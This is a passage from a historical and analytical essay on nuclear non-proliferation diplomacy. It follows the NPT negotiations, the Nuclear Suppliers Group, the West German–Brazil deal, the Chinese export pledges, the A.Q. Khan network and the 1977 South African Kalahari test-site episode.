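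Soviet officials repeatedly raised the MLF. When Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, raised it in the autumn of 1963, Rusk brought up Soviet help for China's programme. He said the Soviet Union "had slept with China" and could not protest that the Americans were "holding the hand of Miss Germany". Each government had helped an ally in ways the other considered dangerous.

The United States and the Soviet Union put forward rival drafts in 1965. The American draft would have allowed an alliance to have a joint nuclear force, as long as no additional state or organisation gained the independent power to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft would have denied the allies any part in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons.

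China's test did not immediately resolve this dispute. President Johnson responded by appointing a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, and in January 1965 it recommended a vigorous non-proliferation policy that included a treaty. Burr and Richelson explain that Johnson held back partly because the committee had raised awkward questions about the MLF, which the State Department still supported. Rusk had blocked a 1961 proposal to help India test a bomb before China did, but he now encouraged secret studies of a "nuclear weapons bank" that India and perhaps others could draw on in a confrontation with China.

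This record complicates Miller's argument that the Chinese test created the belief in nuclear dominoes. CIA analysts had already suggested in early 1961 that a Chinese or Israeli bomb might lead others to follow. The test made the danger more urgent, but officials disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted a treaty for all countries, while Rusk was prepared to consider giving threatened friendly countries access to American weapons.

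The MLF lost support over the next two years, partly because the European allies disagreed about it. In late 1966 American and Soviet negotiators worked out the language that became Articles I and II of the NPT. The United States gave up the option of transferring nuclear weapons to an alliance force. In return, the Soviet Union stopped trying to outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. American weapons could remain in Europe in American custody, and the allies could help plan their use. That December NATO created a Nuclear Planning Group in which West Germany had a seat.

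The treaty does not mention these arrangements. Washington wrote down its interpretation and showed it to its allies and to Soviet officials, who did not object. The silence allowed Moscow to tell its own allies that it had blocked a West German bomb, and Washington to tell Bonn that the protection it relied on would continue.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving Article III, on inspections, blank. West Germany and its partners in Euratom, the European nuclear agency, wanted to keep their own inspectors, but the Soviet Union objected that this meant allies would be inspecting one another. The negotiators eventually allowed states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA as a group, so that Euratom could keep its system while the IAEA checked the results. West German industry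 also feared that inspections would put it at a disadvantage against American competitors. In response, the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open their civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA.

### What the other states obtained

The drafts of August 1967 contained no article on disarmament and would have bound members indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons spent the following months trying to improve these terms. They won concessions but could not change the basic division between states that would keep the bomb and states that would renounce it.

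Mexico pressed successfully for a stronger Article IV. The August draft recognised a right to take part in exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology, and the final text added that members in a position to do so should help others develop it. Several governments, including Mexico and Sweden, also wanted an obligation on the nuclear powers, which resulted in Article VI's commitment to negotiate on disarmament. Italy and others objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final version ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the members would decide how long to extend it.

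The time limit was the firmest of the three concessions to the other members. Articles IV and VI depend on what the leading powers later choose to do, since Article IV specifies no amount of help and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The time limit required nothing further from the superpowers and guaranteed the other members a vote in 1995, when they could in principle have let the treaty lapse. They had only one such vote, however, and they used it to extend the treaty indefinitely.

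The General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It came into force in March 1970, and 57 states had joined by the end of that year, according to Squassoni.

### Bringing in West Germany and Romania

West Germany had promised its Western allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. The NPT would make this promise much broader and extend it to the Soviet Union. Many conservatives disliked the idea. Franz Josef Strauss, then finance minister, compared the treaty to Versailles, the punitive peace Germany had to accept after the First World War.

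The United States had great influence over West Germany because its troops and nuclear weapons protected the country. It used some of that influence to press West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also spent years removing West German objections. Kurt Georg Kiesinger's coalition government still never signed. His successor, Willy Brandt, wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, and his government signed on 28 November 1969, about five weeks after taking office. West Germany completed ratification only in May 1975, after Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how inspections would work.

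West Germany's signature was a success for the treaty, but it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed. The country's dependence on the United States made building its own bomb very risky throughout the period, but it signed only after voters had changed the government. The American promise of continued protection probably mattered as much as any threat, since West Germany could sign without giving up the weapons that defended it.

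The Soviet Union also had trouble with an ally, Romania, which was pursuing a more independent foreign policy under Nicolae Ceaușescu. Romania objected that the draft asked too little of the nuclear powers, and wanted firmer commitments to disarm, guarantees for states without nuclear weapons, and fairer inspections. At a meeting of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in Sofia in March 1968, Romania refused to endorse the draft, and the other members issued a statement supporting it without Romania.

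Romania made its objections public but voted for the treaty in June and signed on 1 July, the day it opened for signature, so it avoided being alone in staying out. Moscow had less success with Cuba, which depended on it heavily but voted against the treaty and remained outside it until 2002. Neither superpower could order its side to join, but each could make sure that a reluctant ally had no rival patron offering it a bomb.

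### India's objection

India had supported the idea of a treaty but rejected the one the superpowers wrote. It argued that the states with nuclear weapons should stop producing them at the same time as the other states promised not to start. Otherwise, the states without nuclear weapons would have to accept inspections and permanent inferiority while the nuclear states kept building more. India thought that restricting only the states without them addressed the less dangerous half of the problem.

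The usual reply is that an unequal treaty can still leave most of its weaker members better off. A state that renounces the bomb gets the same promise from its neighbours, along with inspections that help it judge whether they are keeping it. A state that mainly fears a local arms race may value this more than equality with the United States or the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman's argument that most states complied willingly depends on this kind of benefit, which also helps explain why so many governments joined the treaty despite criticising it.

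The reply was much weaker in India's case. India worried most about its neighbour China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. The NPT recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state, so even perfect compliance would have left India facing a Chinese bomb. Pakistan, India's other rival, was unlikely to sign if India did not.

India therefore asked the great powers for security guarantees in 1967. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. The promise fell well short of an alliance, and any permanent member could veto Council action. India did not sign the treaty.

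Moscow disliked India's campaign mainly because Soviet officials feared it would encourage opposition in West Germany, according to Nuti in Maddux and Macdonald, who draws on Szalontai's research. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). He added that if India or Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, it would cause no serious international tension, but West German weapons would create the danger of a third world war.

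### Why the superpowers changed their minds

Nuti uses this evidence to criticise Coe and Vaynman, who trace superpower collusion to the trouble France and China caused their patrons. He thinks they treat non-proliferation too much in isolation and understate two wider causes.

The first cause is the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. While the United States was almost safe from attack, it could place weapons in Europe and share some control over them to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally's mistake might cause America's destruction, so Washington wanted control in as few hands as possible. The second is Soviet fear of West Germany. Nuti argues that worsening relations with China gave Moscow even more reason to settle matters in Europe.

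The documents strongly support his argument about West Germany. Soviet officials repeatedly answered American questions about China by complaining about the MLF, and they rejected joint action against China in both 1963 and 1964. They agreed on the central articles of the NPT once the United States had given up the option of a joint NATO force. Their refusal to act against China suggests that its behaviour was not their main reason for colluding with the United States.

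His argument about *parity*, meaning roughly equal nuclear forces, needs more care. Parity cannot explain the agreement on Articles I and II, because the two sides settled them in 1966, when the United States still had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. Vulnerability can explain it, since even a smaller Soviet force could by then have destroyed many American cities. Nuti's explanation also relies on this vulnerability.

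Coe and Vaynman's explanation still accounts for part of the record. Moscow stopped helping China's nuclear programme before it began serious treaty talks in 1962. Trouble with China and France can explain why each superpower became unwilling to arm its own allies, but Soviet fear of West Germany better explains why Moscow wanted a treaty that bound Washington's allies.

The difference matters for judging how general the superpowers' commitment was. If Moscow mainly wanted to restrain West Germany, its interest in restraining other countries should have weakened once Bonn accepted the treaty. Moscow's silence after India's 1974 test fits this prediction. But Bonn had signed the treaty and not yet ratified it, contrary to what Nuti says, and Moscow's wish to balance China could also explain the silence.

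## The archival record: agreements among suppliers

The NPT required its members to make inspections a condition of their nuclear exports, but it did not stop them from selling enrichment plants or reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. By the early 1970s several countries, most of them American allies, could sell one or the other. One of these suppliers, France, had not joined the treaty.

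### Why suppliers undercut one another

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe argues that trade largely determines how far nuclear weapons spread. Suppliers want market share and pursue the same contracts, so a buyer can play them off against each other. Even a supplier negotiating alone knows that its customer can go elsewhere. Suppliers compete on price, quality and how little they ask about the buyer's intentions.

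The great powers want to limit the trade in nuclear technology, and Gheorghe thinks their best tool is a cartel whose members agree not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants and to demand inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. She considers this more effective than sanctions, bombing or threats to abandon an ally, because a state that can still buy the technology can withstand the sanctions, rebuild what was bombed, or acquire its own deterrent.

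A cartel is easiest to create when there is only one great power, which has no rival to coordinate with. Two great powers can create one if their rivalry is mild, since each can watch the suppliers on its own side. With three or more, agreement is harder and each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Intense rivalry makes a cartel less effective whether there are two great powers or more. Gheorghe therefore expects nuclear weapons to spread fastest among several hostile great powers and to stop spreading when one power dominates.

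India benefited from this competition in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Each superpower wanted to make the sale partly because it feared the other would do too little to prevent an Indian bomb. Competition among Western allies helped India even more. France had agreed in 1951 to work towards a reactor, and a British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied the design for a better reactor on better terms. American reprocessing technology later helped India separate the plutonium for its 1974 test.

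To test the theory more widely, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that built nuclear weapons, seven did so by 1974, during what she considers a period of intense superpower rivalry. Two followed between 1975 and 1990, and only North Korea has done so since.

The pattern fits Gheorghe's theory, but ten cases could fit several other theories too. The first seven include the United States, which built its bomb before there was a nuclear market. Gheorghe also classes all of 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry, although it includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the missile disputes of the early 1980s. The NPT was gaining members in the same years, so the effect of trade controls is hard to isolate.

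*The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* gives a different account of what happens when one power dominates. When the United States was dominant, it had less need to sell reactors for influence, while Russia had more, because such sales let it compete without risking a military confrontation. Russia lent Belarus $10 billion for a power plant that made little economic sense but helped tie the country to Moscow. Both accounts can be right, since Russia mainly exported power reactors and Gheorghe is most concerned with enrichment and reprocessing. But if a supplier sells for influence, compensating it for lost profits may not be enough to make it stop.

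### Seven suppliers meet in London

A group of exporters chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger had already drawn up a *trigger list*, so called because exporting anything on it triggered a requirement for inspections. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, buyers had to promise not to use the items for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards and impose the same conditions if they re-exported them. But the list left out enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France did not belong to the group. American officials warned in March 1974 that other suppliers might ignore the rules if they expected France to undercut them.

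Two months later India tested its device. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water sold to India had been "lousy". That August he decided to approach the Soviet Union and France about common rules for exporters. He did not want the United States to police proliferation alone when it threatened many other countries sooner. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the main suppliers, and he chose the meeting.

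The Soviet Union was easy to recruit. The United States approached it in October 1974, and by late December it had agreed to attend. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter, and it already followed similar rules in its own dealings.

France took several months longer. Its diplomats feared that poorer countries would accuse France of joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and that the other suppliers would isolate it and press it to change its policies. The United States needed France because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without it. Washington had some leverage because it supplied France with highly enriched uranium. Giscard d'Estaing, the French president, was also becoming more worried about proliferation. Kissinger persuaded France by promising that the suppliers would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep their meetings confidential.

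Bringing in the Soviet Union thus took less effort than persuading France, an American ally. Moscow had few sales to lose and had long wanted tighter controls on the West, whereas France had contracts to protect and a foreign policy built on independence from Washington. Most of the suppliers that needed restraining were on the American side, so if each superpower was expected to keep its own side in order, Washington had more to do.

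The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in April 1975. They became known as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). By November they had negotiated a set of guidelines, which Springsteen (1975), in *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines*, sent to the White House at the end of the year. As the Digital Archive summarises them, suppliers would:

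- ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives;
- require physical protection for nuclear plants and materials;
- export items on the trigger list only under IAEA safeguards;
- show restraint in transferring sensitive technology, facilities and materials;
- encourage supplier involvement in sensitive plants and multinational control over them.

The suppliers also agreed to consult one another about sensitive cases. Their trigger list went further than the Zangger Committee's by covering enrichment and reprocessing technology, including the know-how to run a centrifuge plant.

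Each government applied the guidelines, which were not a treaty, through its own export policy. They called only for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and left each supplier to decide what that meant. Gheorghe writes that members had to refrain from selling these plants to countries without them, which makes the rule sound firmer than it was.

### What France and West Germany refused

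The suppliers disagreed mainly about how much of a buyer's nuclear programme to inspect. If safeguards covered only imports, a country could still make bomb material in a plant it had built itself. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's test, wanted buyers to accept *full-scope safeguards*, which cover every nuclear facility in the country. Vest reported the dispute to Kissinger in *September 16-17 Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting* (1975).

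France objected that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which it had refused to accept itself. It suggested inspecting any material produced in an exported facility, which it argued would achieve almost the same result. Kissinger's original proposal had included the substance of full-scope safeguards, but he would not risk losing France over them. A British compromise also failed in November, and France agreed only to consider the idea later. Another American proposal would have required supplier involvement in enrichment and reprocessing plants, but strong opposition reduced it to a recommendation.

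Britain proposed full-scope safeguards again at a meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in November 1976. According to a confidential British report on the meeting, reproduced in *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023), the American delegates could not agree to anything until the new administration took office. President Carter then reversed Kissinger's approach and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. Most members supported them, but France and West Germany still refused, and French officials talked of leaving the group.

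The suppliers' group had begun to admit other Western and Soviet-bloc countries. Most of the group, including France, supported an American proposal for lasting restraint on enrichment and reprocessing exports, but West Germany was uncomfortable with it. Vest (1976), in *London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting*, attributed West Germany's hesitation partly to a large contract with Brazil.

The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members could not agree on what to do next. Governments continued to use the guidelines, which the IAEA had just published, but the suppliers did not meet again until after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Its members were therefore not meeting to coordinate their sales for most of the period in which Gheorghe credits the cartel with slowing proliferation. According to the National Security Archive, Washington instead pressed individual members to block particular exports,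 including some to Pakistan. This American diplomacy may explain more of the restraint than the group itself does.

Romania was still able to buy sensitive equipment despite suppliers' agreements. In 1978 it bought *hot cells*, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium, from a French company that offered a better price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. In 1983 Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, ordered scientists to use them to extract plutonium, and they succeeded two years later. Romania never built a large reprocessing plant, which Gheorghe attributes to tighter controls on suppliers. But the revolution of 1989 had also removed Ceaușescu, who wanted to keep a weapons option open.

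### The West German sale to Brazil

On 27 June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, West Germany and Brazil signed an agreement for eight nuclear power plants, enrichment facilities and training. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts its value at about 12 billion marks and calls it the largest single export in German history. Brazil's military government had refused to join the NPT and wanted to keep the option of building a nuclear explosive.

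The United States had been Brazil's main nuclear partner and unintentionally helped bring about the sale. In August 1974 its Atomic Energy Commission announced that it could not guarantee fuel for Brazil's future reactors, because the oil crisis had raised demand for enriched uranium. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020) describes how the Brazilian government concluded that it could not rely on Washington and looked to Europe for the means to make its own fuel. Early in 1975 the American company Bechtel offered Brazil reactors and an enrichment plant. The State Department ruled out transferring enrichment technology, but West Germany went ahead with its own offer.

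Bandarra thinks West Germany made the decision mainly for domestic political reasons. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had taken office after a spy scandal forced Willy Brandt to resign, and he needed to reduce unemployment. His government expected the agreement to create more than 100,000 jobs over fifteen years and to help its nuclear industry compete with American and French firms. It also wanted to develop the *jet nozzle*, an unproven enrichment method that separates uranium isotopes by forcing gas through a curved channel.

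Brazil had wanted gas centrifuges, which are much more efficient. West Germany shared its centrifuge technology with Britain and the Netherlands through a company called Urenco, and Bandarra reports that both partners vetoed the export. Patti and Spektor credit American pressure with stopping it. But their chronology suggests a smaller American role, because West German officials had decided against exporting centrifuges by May 1974 and Washington learned of the negotiations only in late August. American pressure may have helped hold West Germany to that decision. Britain and the Netherlands were in a stronger position than Washington to stop the export, because they partly owned the technology and could refuse permission.

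West German officials believed the jet nozzle enrichment process was safe to sell because it used so much electricity and, they claimed, could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. South Africa later adapted the process to make weapons-grade uranium. An agreement to withhold only the most dangerous technology depends on suppliers knowing which technology that is, and the West German officials misjudged the jet nozzle.

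The London talks did little to stop the sale. West Germany signed before the suppliers had finished their guidelines, and the French condition protected contracts made before then. West Germany had also promised its partners that it would impose strict safeguards on Brazil. The Americans also had to consider that France might take the order instead. Three days before the signing, a German newspaper reported that Kissinger would not protest, under a headline that included the words "otherwise Paris will step in".

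Carter later pressed West Germany to abandon the agreement, and the Soviet Union apparently did so as well. In a March 1977 cable published by the Digital Archive, Brazil's ambassador in Bonn reported on a *Der Spiegel* article about Soviet pressure. West Germany refused to cancel the agreement, but it delivered far less than promised. The Wilson Center attributes this to rising costs, technical and administrative problems, outside pressure and declining support for nuclear power in Bonn. Cooperation had almost stopped by the end of the 1970s, and the first reactor built under the agreement did not start operating until 2000.

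Brazil responded by starting a separate programme to master enrichment on its own, and in 1987 it announced that it had succeeded. Pressure on its supplier probably delayed Brazil, but it also gave Brazilian officials a reason to develop technology that no foreign government could withhold. In his assessment of the guidelines, Vest had warned Kissinger that they could not prevent such homegrown programmes.

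### Full safeguards and the exception for India

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme using equipment from many foreign companies. The NSG's members met again and agreed in Warsaw in 1992 to require full-scope safeguards for new exports to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. They also adopted controls on *dual-use* goods, such as precision machine tools, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also help make a bomb.

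Gheorghe credits the change to the United States, which no longer had a rival superpower. American pressure mattered, but West Germany and France had already adopted the rule for themselves in 1990 and 1991. Revelations about German companies' exports to Iraq and Libya had embarrassed the West German government, and France was preparing to join the NPT. Canada's 1975 proposal became a common rule in 1992, after its two main opponents had changed their minds.

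In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India. President George W. Bush wanted closer relations with India, partly to balance China, and had promised in 2005 to seek civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It would keep its weapons and remain outside the NPT.

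By 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had 45 members and still decided by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted exempting India from the group's export rules, and a meeting in August ended without agreement. After intense American lobbying, the members approved the exemption on 6 September.

Supporters argued that more than thirty years of denial had failed to disarm India. The exemption would at least bring more of India's reactors under inspection, and India had not helped other countries build bombs. Critics replied that India was receiving the main benefit of NPT membership without giving up its weapons. Imported fuel for its civilian reactors could also free its own scarce uranium for bombs. Both arguments have merit, but the critics also identified a wider harm, because governments that had renounced nuclear weapons could see that a country outside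 the treaty might obtain the same trade if a leading power wanted its friendship.

China has made its own exception for Pakistan. It joined the NSG in 2004 and later agreed to supply Pakistan with more reactors at Chashma. It defended the sales as part of an arrangement made before it joined. In Gheorghe's view, these sales undermine the rule against trade with states outside the NPT. The powers have also disagreed about membership since 2011, when the group began to consider admitting India. The United States and Russia supported India's admission, while China opposed it and favoured Pakistan.

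### The American-Chinese export pledges

In the 1990s the United States tried to get China, a rival that was itself a supplier, to stop selling missile and nuclear technology to Pakistan and Iran. In 1974, by contrast, Washington had asked a rival with few exports to help restrain other suppliers.

The missile dispute began with the M-11, a Chinese missile that could carry a nuclear warhead about 300 kilometres. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for helping Pakistan acquire M-11 technology. China promised in early 1992 to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement among suppliers to restrict missile exports. Washington lifted the sanctions, and four similar exchanges followed.

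| Issue | American pressure or offer | Chinese promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles for Pakistan, 1991–92 | Sanctions on two companies, then a waiver | To observe the MTCR's guidelines | American intelligence concluded that complete M-11s had reached Pakistan |
| Missiles for Pakistan, 1993–94 | New sanctions that blocked satellite exports, then a waiver | To export no ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km | No confirmed deliveries of more complete missiles, but continued help with parts and production |
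| Nuclear aid to Pakistan, 1996 | A threat of sanctions and a temporary freeze on export financing | To give no help to nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards | American intelligence could not rule out further contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme |
| Nuclear aid to Iran, 1997–98 | Access to American civilian nuclear technology | To start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | China cancelled a uranium conversion plant, but Iran built one using Chinese designs |
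| Missile technology, 2000–02 | A waiver of sanctions for past transfers | To help no country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export controls | New American sanctions over Pakistan in 2001; China published its controls in 2002 |

The first promise left much open to dispute. The MTCR's guidelines cover components and production technology as well as complete missiles, but China did not accept that its promise went that far. China also questioned whether the M-11 had enough range to count. The 1994 promise resolved the question of range by referring to a missile's inherent capability, so that a supplier could not escape the limit by advertising a shorter range, but it left the status of components unresolved.

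China also linked its restraint to American behaviour. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, which Beijing regarded as a breach of an earlier American promise. According to press accounts of American intelligence, more than 30 M-11 missiles arrived in Pakistan soon afterwards. The timing suggests retaliation, though China may have intended to deliver them anyway, because Pakistan was a close partner against India.

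Washington was reluctant to establish that China had broken its promise. American law required much heavier sanctions for complete missiles than for components, and American companies wanted to launch their satellites on Chinese rockets. A government has a reason to demand a very high standard of proof when its own sanctions would hurt it, and for years the Clinton administration said it lacked enough evidence that complete missiles had arrived.

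China made its 1996 promise after a state-owned Chinese company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which support the spinning parts of gas centrifuges, to Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory. Beijing said that senior officials had not known about the sale. The United States accepted this explanation and imposed no sanctions once China had made the promise. China could then continue to build reactors in Pakistan under inspection.

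The United States got more from the 1997 agreement on Iran. China gave its assurances in writing before a summit in Washington, and President Clinton then brought into force a nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries had signed in 1985. China could finish two small projects in Iran but had to cancel the conversion plant, which would have turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. China largely kept this promise, but Iran had already received the designs and completed a conversion plant at Isfahan without China's help.

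Several factors probably explain the better result. The agreement named particular projects, so American officials could tell whether China had stopped them. China also received something of commercial value, and it had less at stake in Iran than in Pakistan, which it relied on to balance India. Similar bargains between rivals will probably be hardest to enforce when the seller is arming a state it considers important to its own security.

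The promises may also have prevented sales that never became public. China reportedly planned to sell Syria the M-9, a missile with a longer range than the M-11, and apparently never delivered it. But the United States repeatedly waived penalties for past exports in return for clearer versions of promises China had already made. These deals gave China written export rules and officials who could enforce them, but China also learned that the penalties were negotiable.

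### Suppliers without a state's permission

Gheorghe treats each exporting country as a single supplier because companies need their government's approval to sell nuclear technology. The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan exploited the cases in which companies did not need approval. Its members bought or manufactured centrifuge parts in several countries, described them as ordinary industrial goods and shipped them through trading companies, many in Dubai.

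The NSG's members knew that their first trigger list was weak because it left out dual-use equipment. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that Khan's buyers were trying to obtain inverters for Pakistan. These devices control the electricity supply to centrifuges. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

It is unclear how far Khan's network was a private business. Pakistan's government blamed Khan and his associates, but Gheorghe notes that the government's interest in exporting centrifuges has made experts sceptical. Khan used state laboratories and sometimes government aircraft, which would have been difficult without help from officials. If officials approved some of the sales, the network was partly a state supplier that the government could deny involvement in.

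American and British intelligence services had penetrated the network by 2003. That October they learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. They asked its owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers but overlooked another, which reached Libya in March 2004.

Libya had begun secret disarmament talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, before the seizure, but the seizure made its programme much harder to deny. In December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never allowed foreign investigators to question him.

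Many of the parts on the ship came from a Malaysian factory. The company said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police found that it had broken no law. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010, and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had none until 2007. Neither country belonged to the NSG, so NSG rules did not apply in some of the places where the network did much of its business.

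UN Security Council Resolution 1540 did apply to these countries, as it does to every state. President Bush had asked the Council for such a measure in September 2003, a month before the seizure. The five permanent members negotiated among themselves for several months before bringing a draft to the rest of the Council. China insisted on removing a reference to intercepting ships. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004.

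States must outlaw private groups' attempts to acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They must also account for and protect related materials, police their borders and control exports, including goods that only pass through their ports. Several governments objected that the Council was making law for countries that had no part in writing it. Pakistan, then an elected member, shared this concern but voted in favour after receiving assurances that the resolution would not lead automatically to enforcement.

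A Security Council committee tracks how states carry out the resolution. By its 2022 review, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report, up from 176 at the 2016 review. North Korea was among the eight that had not. The Council then extended the committee's mandate until November 2032.

These figures measure participation more than control. A state counts as having reported even if its laws are incomplete, and the committee cannot punish it for failing to enforce them. The committee's reviews have found fewer controls on biological materials than on nuclear and chemical ones. Many poorer governments lack trained customs officers or laboratories that can recognise a controlled item, so the committee spends much of its effort matching these governments with countries willing to help.

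## The archival record: joint and divided pressure on single states, 1975 to 1991

Export rules slow a government that has to buy its technology abroad, but they do much less against one that can make its own or has already bought what it needs. Leading powers then have to change that government's mind. Between 1975 and 1991 the United States tried to do this with South Africa, Taiwan, South Korea and Pakistan. The Soviet Union helped the United States press South Africa, no rival helped it with Taiwan or South Korea, and China helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons.

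### South Africa and the Kalahari test site

South Africa had large uranium deposits and by 1967 had developed its own way to enrich uranium in the laboratory by spinning gas inside a small fixed tube. Some accounts trace this method to the German jet nozzle, but the Institute for Science and International Security thinks they exaggerate the link, because the separating parts differ and South African engineers needed years of trial and error. South Africa refused to join the NPT, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on nuclear explosives and an underground test site.

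The position of South Africa's white government worsened. Portugal left Angola and Mozambique in 1975, Cuban troops arrived in Angola to fight for the side South Africa opposed, and Congress ended secret American support for South Africa's intervention there. In the same year the United States stopped supplying fuel for Safari-1, a research reactor it had provided, and later refused to refund South Africa's payment. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of the South African case, this made South Africa the first target of American sanctions over proliferation.

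South Africa dug two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, 385 and 216 metres deep, under the pretence of drilling for water. Soviet satellites photographed the site in July 1977. On 6 August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to ask for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, as the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts. He sent the British prime minister a similar letter two days later. On 15 August Carter told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to a newspaper article of the time, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*.

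Moscow may have asked for help earlier. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, told the Institute that Soviet officials had raised the programme with the Americans in 1976 and mentioned a strike on the enrichment plant as one option. He said the Americans rejected it. Gerhardt heard this from a Russian contact, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, the Soviet Union proposed to the United States roughly what Kennedy had proposed to Khrushchev in 1963.

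The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and almost nothing to withhold from it. Brezhnev pointed out in his letter that the Americans had the "necessary channels and possibilities" to restrain South Africa. His government made the discovery and then publicized it through its news agency, which also accused NATO and Israel of helping South Africa. The direct pressure came from the United States, Britain, France and West Germany.

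France was the most important country after the United States because it was the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power programme and was to build two reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, a memorandum of 13 August, Farley (1977) proposed that Washington and Paris jointly ask to inspect the site, and that the United States end all nuclear cooperation if South Africa refused. Farley wanted to act before 22 August, when a conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos, because other governments might otherwise take the matter to the UN Security Council.

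On 18 August the American ambassador warned the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that a test or any further step towards a bomb would have "the most serious consequences for all aspects of our relations". France threatened to cut off fuel for Koeberg. In *South African Nuclear Problem*, Richardson (1977), a member of the White House staff, proposed further pressure if South Africa held out, through an emergency meeting of the nuclear suppliers and a public statement that Washington would not discourage Security Council action.

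South African officials at first denied everything and asked for proof. Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, sent a letter describing a drilling rig, a tower and an airstrip at the site, and Botha later recalled the ambassador putting ten or twelve photographs on his desk. But the United States did not insist on a confession. Carter wrote in the margin of a memorandum, "If they have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so". The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) shows that by 19 August the United States was ready to drop the inspection in return for three assurances: that South Africa did not have or intend to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no nuclear test would take place in the country.

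South Africa gave the assurances, and Carter announced them on 23 August, seventeen days after Brezhnev's letter. The head of the nuclear programme had the site closed and the shafts sealed. According to The Independent, Armscor, the state arms company, later confirmed that Vorster stopped the preparations when he learned that "international opinion turned against him". Pressure from both sides of the Cold War worked quickly, and allowing South Africa to deny the truth probably helped.

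However, South Africa gave up less than the Americans thought. American intelligence agencies had assumed that it could explode a bomb within weeks, but its first device had no uranium core, and the enrichment plant would not produce enough material for one until the second half of 1979. South African officials say they were preparing a "cold" test, a rehearsal with a dummy core, and the Institute finds this account plausible.

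The agencies' forecast of the programme's future was better. Brzezinski (1977), in *Information Items*, told Carter on 22 August that they foresaw no circumstances in which South Africa would end it. South Africa also kept the option of testing. In the mid-1980s Armscor built a shed over one of the test shafts, pumped out the water and found the shaft still intact.

### Why the programme went on

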